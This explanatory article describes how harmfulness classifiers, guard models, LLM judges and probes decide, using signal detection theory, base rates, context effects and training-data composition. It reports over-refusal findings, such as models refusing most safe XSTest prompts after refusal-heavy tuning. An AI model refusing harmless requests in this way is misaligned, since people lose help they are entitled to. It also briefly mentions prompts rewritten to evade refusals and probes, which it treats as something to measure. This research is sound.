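# How surrounding examples shift AI judgements of harmful and harmless requests

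## What is a harmfulness classifier, and which examples surround its decision?

A harmfulness classifier is any learned system that sorts requests or texts into harmful and harmless. Some classifiers do only this, while chat models do it implicitly when they answer some requests and decline others. Companies use both kinds to keep AI systems from helping with weapons, fraud or malware, but they also want those systems to help people who ask about related subjects for ordinary reasons.

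A harmfulness classifier is usually based on a written policy, but in practice examples largely determine what it treats as harmful. Some of these examples are in its training data, and others are in the prompt, next to the request it has to classify. Changing the examples can change the verdict on the same request, and the change is not always justified.

A parent who has just found an open bottle of drain cleaner might type, "How much drain cleaner would make a small child seriously ill?" Someone who means to poison a child might type the same words.

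### Four systems that make the decision

A chat model receives the whole conversation so far, along with any instructions from the company that deployed it, and writes a reply. It shows its judgement of a request by either answering it, which is called compliance, or declining it, which is called refusal. The reply carries no explicit label, so someone has to read it and decide whether the model complied or refused. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *WildGuard* that the harmfulness of the reply is a poor guide to this decision. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, the model may explain how or may decline to discuss violence, and both replies are harmless.

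A guard model is a separate model that labels a request or response safe or unsafe before it passes. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a typical example. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it reads text and images and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a list of the content categories violated. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", for content that is harmful only in some contexts or under some policies.

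An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to assess one or more texts, here for harm, and return a label, a rating or a short argument. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to check their data, then compared its labels on 500 items with the majority vote of human annotators. GPT-4 matched the vote on 92% of items for prompt harm and 82% for response harm. The humans also had trouble agreeing with one another on the separate test set, where three annotators per item reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for prompt harm (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Some of the disagreement between classifiers therefore reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful.

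A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. When tested on another dataset, OR-Bench, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. He concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

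### Score, threshold and two errors

Many classifiers compute a score before they return a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule for a probe in one line: flag the request if

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

Here X stands for the activations, f(X) for the probe's raw output and b for a learned offset. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold score above which the system treats an item as harmful.

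Guard models can also supply a score. Shieldstral, an open model from the French company Mistral, answers yes or no to whether a text violates a policy, and Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that the model's raw output values for the answer yield a continuous score. But *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no clear evidence that the token probabilities of guard models such as Llama Guard are calibrated. If they were, about seven in ten items with a score of 0.7 would be harmful. Several commercial services return only the verdict, without a score.

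Suppose the drain-cleaner question scores 0.4. It passes if the threshold is 0.5, but the system flags it if the threshold is 0.3. If the parent asked, the flag is a false alarm, and a refusal that follows from it is an over-refusal, which means the system has declined a harmless request. If the poisoner asked, letting the question through is a missed harm. Over many requests, a lower threshold reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. No threshold gives the right result for both the parent and the poisoner, because the same words in the same surroundings get the same score. The system would need information from outside the request to distinguish between them.

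The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. All of these measures depend on both the threshold and discrimination, which is how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items wherever the threshold lies. Researchers need the methods of signal detection theory to distinguish the effects of the two.

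Qwen3Guard lets its users move the line between safe and unsafe without changing the model's output. In strict mode they count the label "controversial" as unsafe, and in loose mode they count it as safe. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' queries to a chatbot, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The line evidently falls in different places in the two benchmarks, so neither mode is always more accurate.

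Whether missed harm or a false alarm is worse depends on where the classifier is used. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, treats missed harm as the worse error, and even the best model caught only 84% of the harmful samples. Kramár and colleagues, who were preparing cyberattack probes for Google's Gemini, gave the most weight to false alarms on unrelated traffic when they set their thresholds. Their cascade eases this trade-off by using two thresholds. The probe alone decides requests with very low or very high scores, and a language model decides those in between. The language model ran on fewer than 10% of requests, and the pair still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

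### The examples in the training data

Training examples act once, before the classifier meets its first real request. Two methods do most of the work.

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on inputs paired with the desired output, such as a request paired with the label "unsafe". Training on each pair adjusts the model's weights to make the desired output more probable.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, with one output in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the other. For example, a chat model can learn to give a useful answer about drain cleaner instead of a needless refusal.

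Developers also combine the methods. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard model that was trained with both and reasons in text before it gives a verdict.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional classifier collect thousands of labelled examples. The classifier is never given the policy itself, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Any pattern that happens to be in the examples can therefore become part of how it separates safe from unsafe.

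The training set of WildGuard, a guard model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, is an example of such a collection. Newer guard models have surpassed WildGuard, but its training data is public. The set holds 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. Most are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 risk categories, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. An automated procedure then rewrote many of the prompts, both harmful and harmless, in the roundabout style that people use to get past a model's refusals. Another 1,888 prompts come from logs of real conversations, and 9,491 come from older safety datasets written by human annotators.

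The set also contains harmless prompts that look harmful. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write them, modelled on XSTest's ten categories. One asks for the safest way to strike a match, and another asks for the social security number of the fictional Captain Ahab. Another group of prompts deals with sensitive subjects in a safe way. Without such prompts, a violent verb or a request for private data would almost always mean "unsafe" in the training data, and the classifier could rely on those features alone.

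By the published counts, about 54% of the prompts are harmful, excluding 3,501 items that mainly teach the model to recognise refusals. The synthetic prompts are less evenly balanced. Those written in a roundabout style include 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless prompts, but the direct requests include 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless. Most of the human-written prompts are harmless (7,361, compared with 2,130 harmful). The counts alone don't show how much these proportions affect the trained model, but the Qwen Team found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples changed their model's verdicts on borderline prompts.

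Other classifiers supplied many of the labels. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the prompts from real conversations, and GPT-4 filtered much of the synthetic material. Other projects then reused the dataset. *Opir* (2026) lists it among the sources for the guard model AprielGuard, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* notes that the multilingual guard model PolyGuard (no relation to the benchmark of Kang and colleagues) learned partly from machine translations of it. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate probes. A judgement that GPT-4 made in 2024 can therefore be reproduced by a system that has no other connection with GPT-4.

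### Guard models since WildGuard

Later guard models were trained on far more data. Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, was trained on more than 1.19 million samples, with labels decided by a vote among several Qwen models. The training data included boundary pairs, which are two requests with nearly the same wording, one harmful and one harmless, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the start-up Astroware AI on its own model, extends this idea. The company divided harm into fine subcategories and generated a benign counterpart for each, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. It reports a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% across seven benchmarks. *TRACE* (2026) names two more guard models, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which both accept user-defined risk categories.

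Unlike traditional classifiers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from October 2025, takes in a written policy along with the content and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a developer can change what it flags by editing the policy. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a much smaller model, released in August 2026. These designs move some of the guidance about what to flag from the training set to the prompt, but OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model. Other developers have changed the material being classified. *UniGuard* (2026) names AgentDoG, a guard model that examines the record of an AI agent's tool use and intermediate steps instead of a single message.

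### The examples in the prompt

The contents of the prompt influence each decision as the classifier makes it. They include earlier conversation turns, other items in the same batch, documents that a search tool retrieved, and demonstrations, which are example requests placed with their answers before the request to be decided. They work partly through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt and continue it without any change to its weights. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

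The four systems differ in how much of this context they receive. A chat model receives all of it. A guard model receives what its operator passes along. HaloGuard classifies the user's prompt, while Qwen3Guard receives the dialogue and labels the latest message in it. An LLM judge receives neighbouring items only if someone puts several into one prompt. A probe may use activations from just the last few tokens, but those activations depend on all the preceding text, so the surroundings can also affect its decision.

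Surrounding examples can shift a verdict in either direction. Suppose the drain-cleaner question comes at the end of a list of plainly murderous requests, all labelled harmful. If the classifier becomes more likely to flag the question, the verdict has shifted towards the most common label in the surroundings, which is called assimilation. The question might instead look mild by comparison and pass, and this shift away from the label is called contrast. The direction is harder to define when the surroundings are a conversation in which the assistant has answered one harmful request after another. The requests are harmful but the assistant complied with them, so anyone measuring the shift has to state whether they take the requests or the answers as the label. The flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when only the surroundings change, doesn't require that choice, but it doesn't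 show the direction of the shift either.

### When use differs from training

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained or tuned on and the data it receives in use. The difference can be in the inputs, the base rate of harmful requests, or what counts as harmful.

When the inputs shift, the requests look different but the standard of harm stays the same. The drain-cleaner question might appear in the middle of a long pasted document or be spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalize to long ones. They also found that better probe designs handled long prompts but only partly solved the problems of multi-turn conversations and deliberate evasion.

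The base rate is the share of harmful items in a stream, batch or dataset. About half of WildGuard's training prompts are harmful, whereas a homework helper might receive one harmful request in thousands. Even if the classifier's error rates are the same in both settings, a much larger share of its flags will be false alarms in the homework helper.

When the definition of harmful changes, the same request can need a different label. Kang and colleagues give the example of privacy violations, which are defined differently on social media and in a personnel department. Similarly, a poison-control service would want the drain-cleaner question answered at once, while a chatbot for schoolchildren might reasonably refer it to an adult. A classifier trained on examples from one of these settings will make mistakes in the other, even if the wording is familiar and the base rate is unchanged.

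## How can a moved threshold be told from poorer discrimination?

Suppose a guard model catches fewer harmful requests when a long conversation precedes them. The conversation may have raised the threshold, so that the model flags only requests with higher scores than before. Or it may have made the scores of harmful and harmless requests similar. An operator can correct a raised threshold by lowering it again, but no threshold will fix the other problem, because the scores no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

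Signal detection theory separates a moved threshold from poorer discrimination. Psychologists use it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. The primer in *Beyond detection rate* explains its simplest form, in which the evidence for each decision lies on a single scale and the observer answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. For a harmfulness classifier, the evidence is the score, the criterion is the threshold and "present" means "harmful".

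### Two ways to miss more harm

In this example, a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Its scores for harmful requests follow N(2,1), the same bell curve moved two units to the right. These are raw scores, before any function squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The table compares this classifier at two thresholds with a blurred version whose curves are only 1.5 units apart.

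| Separation of the curves | Threshold | Harm caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 makes the classifier miss more harmful requests but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, whereas blurring makes both errors more frequent. On a test with only harmful requests, the blurred classifier would score higher (77%) than the sharper one with the high threshold (69%), so a study needs harmless requests as well.

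The last two columns come from the two rates alone. If H is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags and F the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from its middle. In the second row z(0.69) is 0.5 and z(0.07) is −1.5, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0.5. The number d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination. The number c gives the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, and a positive c means that the classifier flags reluctantly. This makes the method usable for chat models, which provide refusals but no scores.

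Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. If the harmful scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, moving the threshold from 1 to 1.5 would raise the computed d′ from 1.67 to 1.83, even though discrimination had not changed. Researchers who have the scores can avoid this assumption by plotting H against F at every threshold. The area under the resulting curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.92 for the sharper classifier above and 0.86 for the blurred one.

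Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the method to 13 chat models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. They used eight types of prompt with different priorities, such as refusing risky requests or answering directly, and wrote each in three versions, from a vague instruction to an explicit rule with a default for doubtful cases. The type of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for d′. All 13 models had a lower c under prompts that stressed refusal, with an average of 0.30, than under prompts that stressed answering, with an average of 0.55. At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average, a model would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the refusal prompts, and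 74% and 4% under the answering prompts. More explicit prompts also made the models refuse more readily without reliably improving d′.

The evidence is stronger for the ten open models, which answered 850 requests per prompt, than for the three frontier models, which answered 28 to 30. A small language model labelled all the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 sampled responses.

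Not every change in a model's settings acts mainly on the threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, works like a shift in the threshold. In 168,000 trials on factual questions, changing the temperature affected both the threshold and discrimination.

### The best threshold depends on the base rate

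A moved threshold can be the right response to the surroundings. Let d be the separation of the curves and p the base rate, and count a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad. At threshold x the classifier misses a share Φ(x − d) of the harmful items and flags a share 1 − Φ(x) of the harmless ones, where Φ(x) is the area of the standard bell curve to the left of x. The overall error rate is

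E(x) = p Φ(x − d) + (1 − p) [1 − Φ(x)]

Raising x slightly adds misses in proportion to p φ(x − d) and removes false alarms in proportion to (1 − p) φ(x), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Errors are fewest where the two balance:

φ(x − d) / φ(x) = (1 − p) / p

For normal curves the left side equals exp(dx − d²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

x* = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d

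With d = 2, the threshold x* is 1 when half of the requests are harmful and about 2.1 when one in ten is. In 1,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, a threshold of 1 produces 159 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. A threshold of 2.1 reduces the errors to 70, but it misses more than half of the harmful requests.

Suppose the drain-cleaner question scores 1.5. A request with that score has a 73% chance of being harmful in the even mix and a 23% chance in the mostly harmless stream. An ideal judge with no other information would therefore flag it in the first setting and let it pass in the second. This shift is assimilation, and here it reduces errors. People and models may shift less than this ideal judge, or in the opposite direction. The formula applies only if the surrounding requests carry information about the source of the next one. They carry none when an experimenter puts the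 same question after ten harmful requests and then after ten harmless ones.

The formula divides the base-rate term by d, so a classifier with poor discrimination should respond more strongly to the base rate than a good one. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the term inside the logarithm becomes (1 − p) times the severity of a false alarm, divided by p times the severity of a miss. For example, if one request in ten is harmful but a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is again 1.

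### Precision changes when the classifier does not

As with the homework helper, precision falls with the base rate even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

At threshold 1, the sharper classifier above has a precision of 84% when half of the requests are harmful. When one in a hundred is harmful, precision drops to about 5%, because in 1,000 requests the false alarms from the 990 harmless ones far outnumber the 8 harmful ones that the classifier catches. The F1 score falls from 0.84 to 0.10. Comparing the two streams by precision or F1 might therefore suggest a large effect of context, even though the classifier would make the same decision on each request in either stream. Part of an apparent context effect can come from this change in the proportion of harmful requests, which does not affect H, F or the AUC.

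Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the size of the problem using a detector that scanned stock-index futures prices for sudden moves that should mark official economic announcements. They compared its detections with the official calendar. On three sets of candidate dates, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates had a real announcement, its precision was 100%, 91% and 18%. Averaging the first two precision figures would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third set. The formula above, with the detector's hit and false alarm rates, predicted 17.7%.

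A lower false alarm rate can make up for a lower base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical fraud defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of honest interactions. If 1% of 100,000 interactions are attacks, it stops 900 attacks and disturbs 990 honest interactions, so its precision is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, the false alarm rate must be ten times lower to keep precision at about that level.

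### Comparing verdicts with and without the surroundings

Researchers measure a flip rate by presenting the same item alone and in context, then counting how often the verdict changes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) splits these flips into positive ones, which correct an error, and negative ones, which create one. Unlike the flip rate itself, this split requires correct labels. In the paper's test, harmless retrieved documents flipped about 11% of guard models' verdicts on requests, and 72% of those flips were new errors.

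The share of flips that are new errors is easy to misread because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. If the threshold in the worked example moves from 1 to 1.5 with 500 requests of each kind, the classifier makes 75 fewer correct detections and 46 fewer false alarms, so 62% of the flips are new errors. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, the same move results in 15 fewer correct detections and 83 fewer false alarms, so only 15% of the flips are new errors. She and colleagues used only harmful requests for their main figures, so the 72% shows that the guard models missed more harm, but not whether the cause was a moved threshold or poorer discrimination.

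The direction of the flips is more informative. A raised threshold only turns "unsafe" into "safe", for both harmful and harmless items, whereas blurring the scores produces flips in both directions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a nearly pure case of a moved threshold. Five LLM judges assessed records of AI agents' actions, first under a strict safety policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Depending on the judge, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

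Boundary pairs help distinguish a moved threshold from poorer discrimination. Suppose a classifier flags the harmful request in a pair and passes the harmless one. If context raises its threshold, it may pass both, and if context lowers the threshold, it may flag both. A moved threshold alone cannot make it flag the harmless request and pass the harmful one. Reversals of this kind therefore point to a change in the scores or to random variation.

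A finer method is to grade requests by harm and plot the refusal rate against the grade, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. The whole curve shifts sideways if context moves the threshold, and becomes flatter if context weakens discrimination. Research on perception uses the same logic. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* explains how a larger reward for one answer shifts a monkey's response curve towards that answer, while the evidence the monkey receives stays the same.

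### Finding the requests near the boundary

Grading requests by harm in advance is hard. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 requests, with two paraphrases of each. The requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received it in a fresh conversation. The models refused only 0.3% of requests at level 3, which Gondil intended as borderline, but 57% at level 4, "likely harmful". Their boundary was therefore above the level Gondil had chosen for it. Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted 21% of its decisions at level 4, compared with 9% at level 3.

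In this study the signal is the model's own later refusal, so d′ measures how well a model predicts its own behaviour, not how well it recognises harm. The results still show why one number is not enough. Llama had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40) but predicted fewer of its own decisions correctly (80% against 89%). Llama's c was −0.86, which means it predicted refusal far too often. Accuracy also depended on how refusal was defined. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 57% and Llama's stayed at 80%.

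Accuracy was lower on requests that a model refused only some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 99% of the time on requests that it almost always answered and 78% of the time on those that it usually answered. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. The design can hardly support that conclusion, because with three wordings per request the refusal rate is normally 0, one third, two thirds or 1, none of which falls between 40% and 60%.

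Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, start from the model's behaviour instead of a researcher's grades. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for items that a given model passes about half of the time, where passing means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. They ran each item 40 times on each of nine reference models and fitted the Rasch model from educational testing:

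Pr(pass) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in the rule for probes. The model passes half of the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty. The team kept items that at least one reference model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 harmful requests and 299 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. If a new model is too strong or too weak for these items, a search procedure generates more near that model's boundary.

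The search mostly worked. For seven of the nine reference models, the fitted pass rate on newly found harmful requests averaged between 47% and 63%, but for the other two it was 71% and 83%. The predictions for single items were rough. For harmful requests, they were typically off from the observed pass rates by 16 to 34 percentage points. With 40 runs, chance alone would produce errors of about 8 points. One difficulty value per request evidently doesn't capture everything that makes different models refuse it.

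Wang and colleagues measure refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal on separate scales, and comparing the two gives a hint of where a model's threshold lies. Of five models tested after calibration, Falcon-H1R-7B had by far the highest ability at refusing harmful requests (+3.60) and the lowest at answering harmless ones (−2.20), which fits a low threshold. Phi-4 came second on both scales, which a low threshold alone would not explain.

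A context effect is also easiest to see on items near the boundary. A shift of 0.5 on the Rasch scale raises a 50% pass rate to 62%, but a 99% pass rate only to 99.4%. A benchmark of obvious cases can therefore show almost no effect even when the threshold has moved.

### Verdicts that change on a plain rerun

But the same items are also the least stable. Chat models choose their words partly at random, and even at temperature 0, where they should always take the most probable token, small differences in numerical rounding can change the answer. A verdict that flips when the surrounding examples change might have flipped anyway. Interpreting a flip rate therefore requires measuring how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is rerun.

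Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models change between refusing and complying when given the same prompt repeatedly. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts received more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. The instability was concentrated where the standard of harm is unclear. In one model, 89% of copyright requests were unstable across all settings, but no request about self-harm was.

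Some of this noise came from the judge. For 154 prompts, the model Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response in all five runs at temperature 0, but for nine of those prompts the judge labelled the identical responses inconsistently. A study of context effects on refusals therefore has to run each prompt more than once and label each response more than once. Larsen's models are small by current standards, and his figures don't carry over to frontier models.

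Larger models aren't necessarily more stable, though. Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts three times at temperature 0 and found that pairs of verdicts disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.3% for the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. They then reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, and subtracted this rerun disagreement from the share of verdicts that flipped. Before the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini appeared less stable than Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 7.9% of verdicts flipped compared with 4.3%. Afterwards it appeared more stable, at 1.1% compared with 3.6%, and its rate was too small to distinguish from zero.

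Subtracting the disagreement rate between plain runs from the flip rate can hide the effect of context on borderline requests. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability q when it stands alone and q′ in context. Two plain runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and a plain run disagrees with a run in context with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q). The difference is (q′ − q)(1 − 2q), which is zero whenever q is one half, so the corrected flip rate would be zero even if context raised the refusal rate from 50% to 90%. Rerunning the request in both conditions and subtracting the average of the two rerun disagreement rates instead fixes this. The result is (q′ − q)², which is zero only if context has no effect. Reporting q and q′ themselves is better still, because they also show the direction of the effect.

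Studies of LLM judges on other tasks suggest how many repeated runs this takes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge compared 50 pairs of answers for general quality ten times at temperature 0. All ten runs agreed on 40 pairs, and on the other ten pairs, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21% of outcomes changed on a plain rerun when the two models were closely matched. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. For refusals, Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five runs for 99% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90% at temperature 1. One run per condition may therefore be enough to estimate an average over many requests at low temperature, but it can't show that context changed the verdict on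 any particular request.

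## How do the training examples set the boundary?

A training set usually contains many clearly harmful requests and many clearly harmless ones. A classifier can learn to separate the two groups perfectly and still have no settled rule for "How do I kill weeds?", which combines a violent verb with a harmless purpose. How it classifies such a request depends on which features happened to accompany harm in the training examples.

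### Why obvious examples leave the middle open

Suppose a classifier reads only two features of a request: alarming wording, with strength x₁, and harmful intent, with strength x₂. It computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b. The training set contains only obvious cases. Every harmful request has both features, with strengths a₁ and a₂, and every harmless request has neither. The classifier separates the groups as long as w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ is large enough. It can do so by relying on intent, on wording or on any mixture of the two. The question about weeds, which has the wording but not the intent, scores low under some of these solutions and high under others.

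Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, still settles on one of them. Each step changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. If both weights start at zero, they end up in the ratio a₁ : a₂, so the features' contributions to the score are in the ratio a₁² : a₂². If wording is twice as strong as intent, it supplies 80% of the difference in score between an obviously harmless request and an obviously harmful one. A classifier with a threshold halfway between those scores flags the question about weeds and passes a harmful request in mild words. Wording is plausibly the stronger feature, because a single word can reveal it, whereas intent depends on how the words combine.

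More examples of the same obvious kind leave that ratio unchanged. If most of them are harmful, they mainly raise the offset b, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. A boundary pair changes the ratio because its two requests share the alarming wording. Their scores differ only by w₂a₂, so the classifier can label both correctly only if it gives enough weight to intent. Language models have far more features than this and don't start from zero, but their training data can also fail to determine how much they rely on wording and how much on intent.

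Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built the *XSTest* test suite to find models that had learned to judge prompts by their wording. They wrote its unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. With its original system prompt, Llama 2, Meta's open chat model of that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without that system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 16%. Questions that used violent words in a safe context, such as a video game, caused the most trouble. Llama 2 with the system prompt fully refused 24 of these 25 questions. GPT-4 fully refused only 6% of the safe prompts and still refused nearly all the unsafe ones, so answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones were already largely compatible.

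Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. They suspected that words like "killing" had occurred mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several later studies in which surface words triggered refusals, and extends them by measuring how much each word contributes.

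Harmless wording can also trigger refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and examines the wording that remains. In "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", for example, this might be the request for a step-by-step guide. The remaining wording is harmless, but it was paired with refusals in training. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to such wording in its internal activations than harmless requests that it answered.

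### The dose of safety data

The simplest change a developer can make is to the proportion of refusals in the training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned three early open models on each mixture. The safety examples paired harmful requests with safe responses from GPT-3.5, most of them refusals. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 of them, roughly 2% to 5% of the mixture, were enough to reduce it substantially.

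With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training mixture, the same model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal this problem. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. The team had added more refusals but no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the extra examples gave the model little new information about which requests it should not refuse.

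Models that learned from refusals of harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models that learned from refusals of harmful instructions. This would be hard to explain if the models had learned a general concept of harm.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) still cites this experiment for the rule of thumb that about 5% of refusals in the training mix produces safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Later measurements confirm the trade-off but suggest that adjusting the amount of safety data is a less dependable way to control it than this rule implies. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more safety examples improved safety by less and less, while noticeably increasing refusals of safe XSTest prompts. Smaller, carefully selected samples gave a better balance.

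In *DataRx* (2026), adding safety examples could make models safer or less safe, depending on where the examples came from. The study fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mixed with different proportions of safety data. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. With another dataset, BeaverTails, increasing the share of examples made the models less safe. *DataRx* suggests noisy examples and narrow coverage of risks as possible reasons. Safer models usually also refused more harmless requests.

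Developers can vary the number of harmless look-alikes in the training mixture as well as the number of refusals. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples against over-refusal, and found the best balance at 1,200 of each. The equal numbers probably have no general significance, since the search used one base model and one validation set.

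### Boundary pairs as training data

An experiment on political requests measures the effects of such look-alikes in the most detail. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that declines to write propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answers factual questions about the same politics. They used Qwen3-8B, an open chat model from Alibaba, which initially refused 9% of the political requests they wanted it to refuse and 2% of the safe XSTest prompts.

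The team first trained Qwen3-8B on refusals alone. A generator divided politics into subtopics and then into particular points, and turned these into about 40,000 requests from users with different personas and writing styles. Qwen3-8B wrote the refusals itself, under an instruction to refuse, and WildGuard checked that each response was a refusal. With one attempt per request, 20% of the requests had no accepted refusal. Dropping them might have removed the hardest cases, so the team also tried repeated attempts with stronger instructions, which left 0.2% without an accepted refusal.

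After four passes through this more complete set, the model refused 85% of the harmful political requests. The average share of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%, although the training had covered only politics. But the model now refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts. Most of the apparent gain in general safety may therefore have come from the model becoming more likely to refuse any request.

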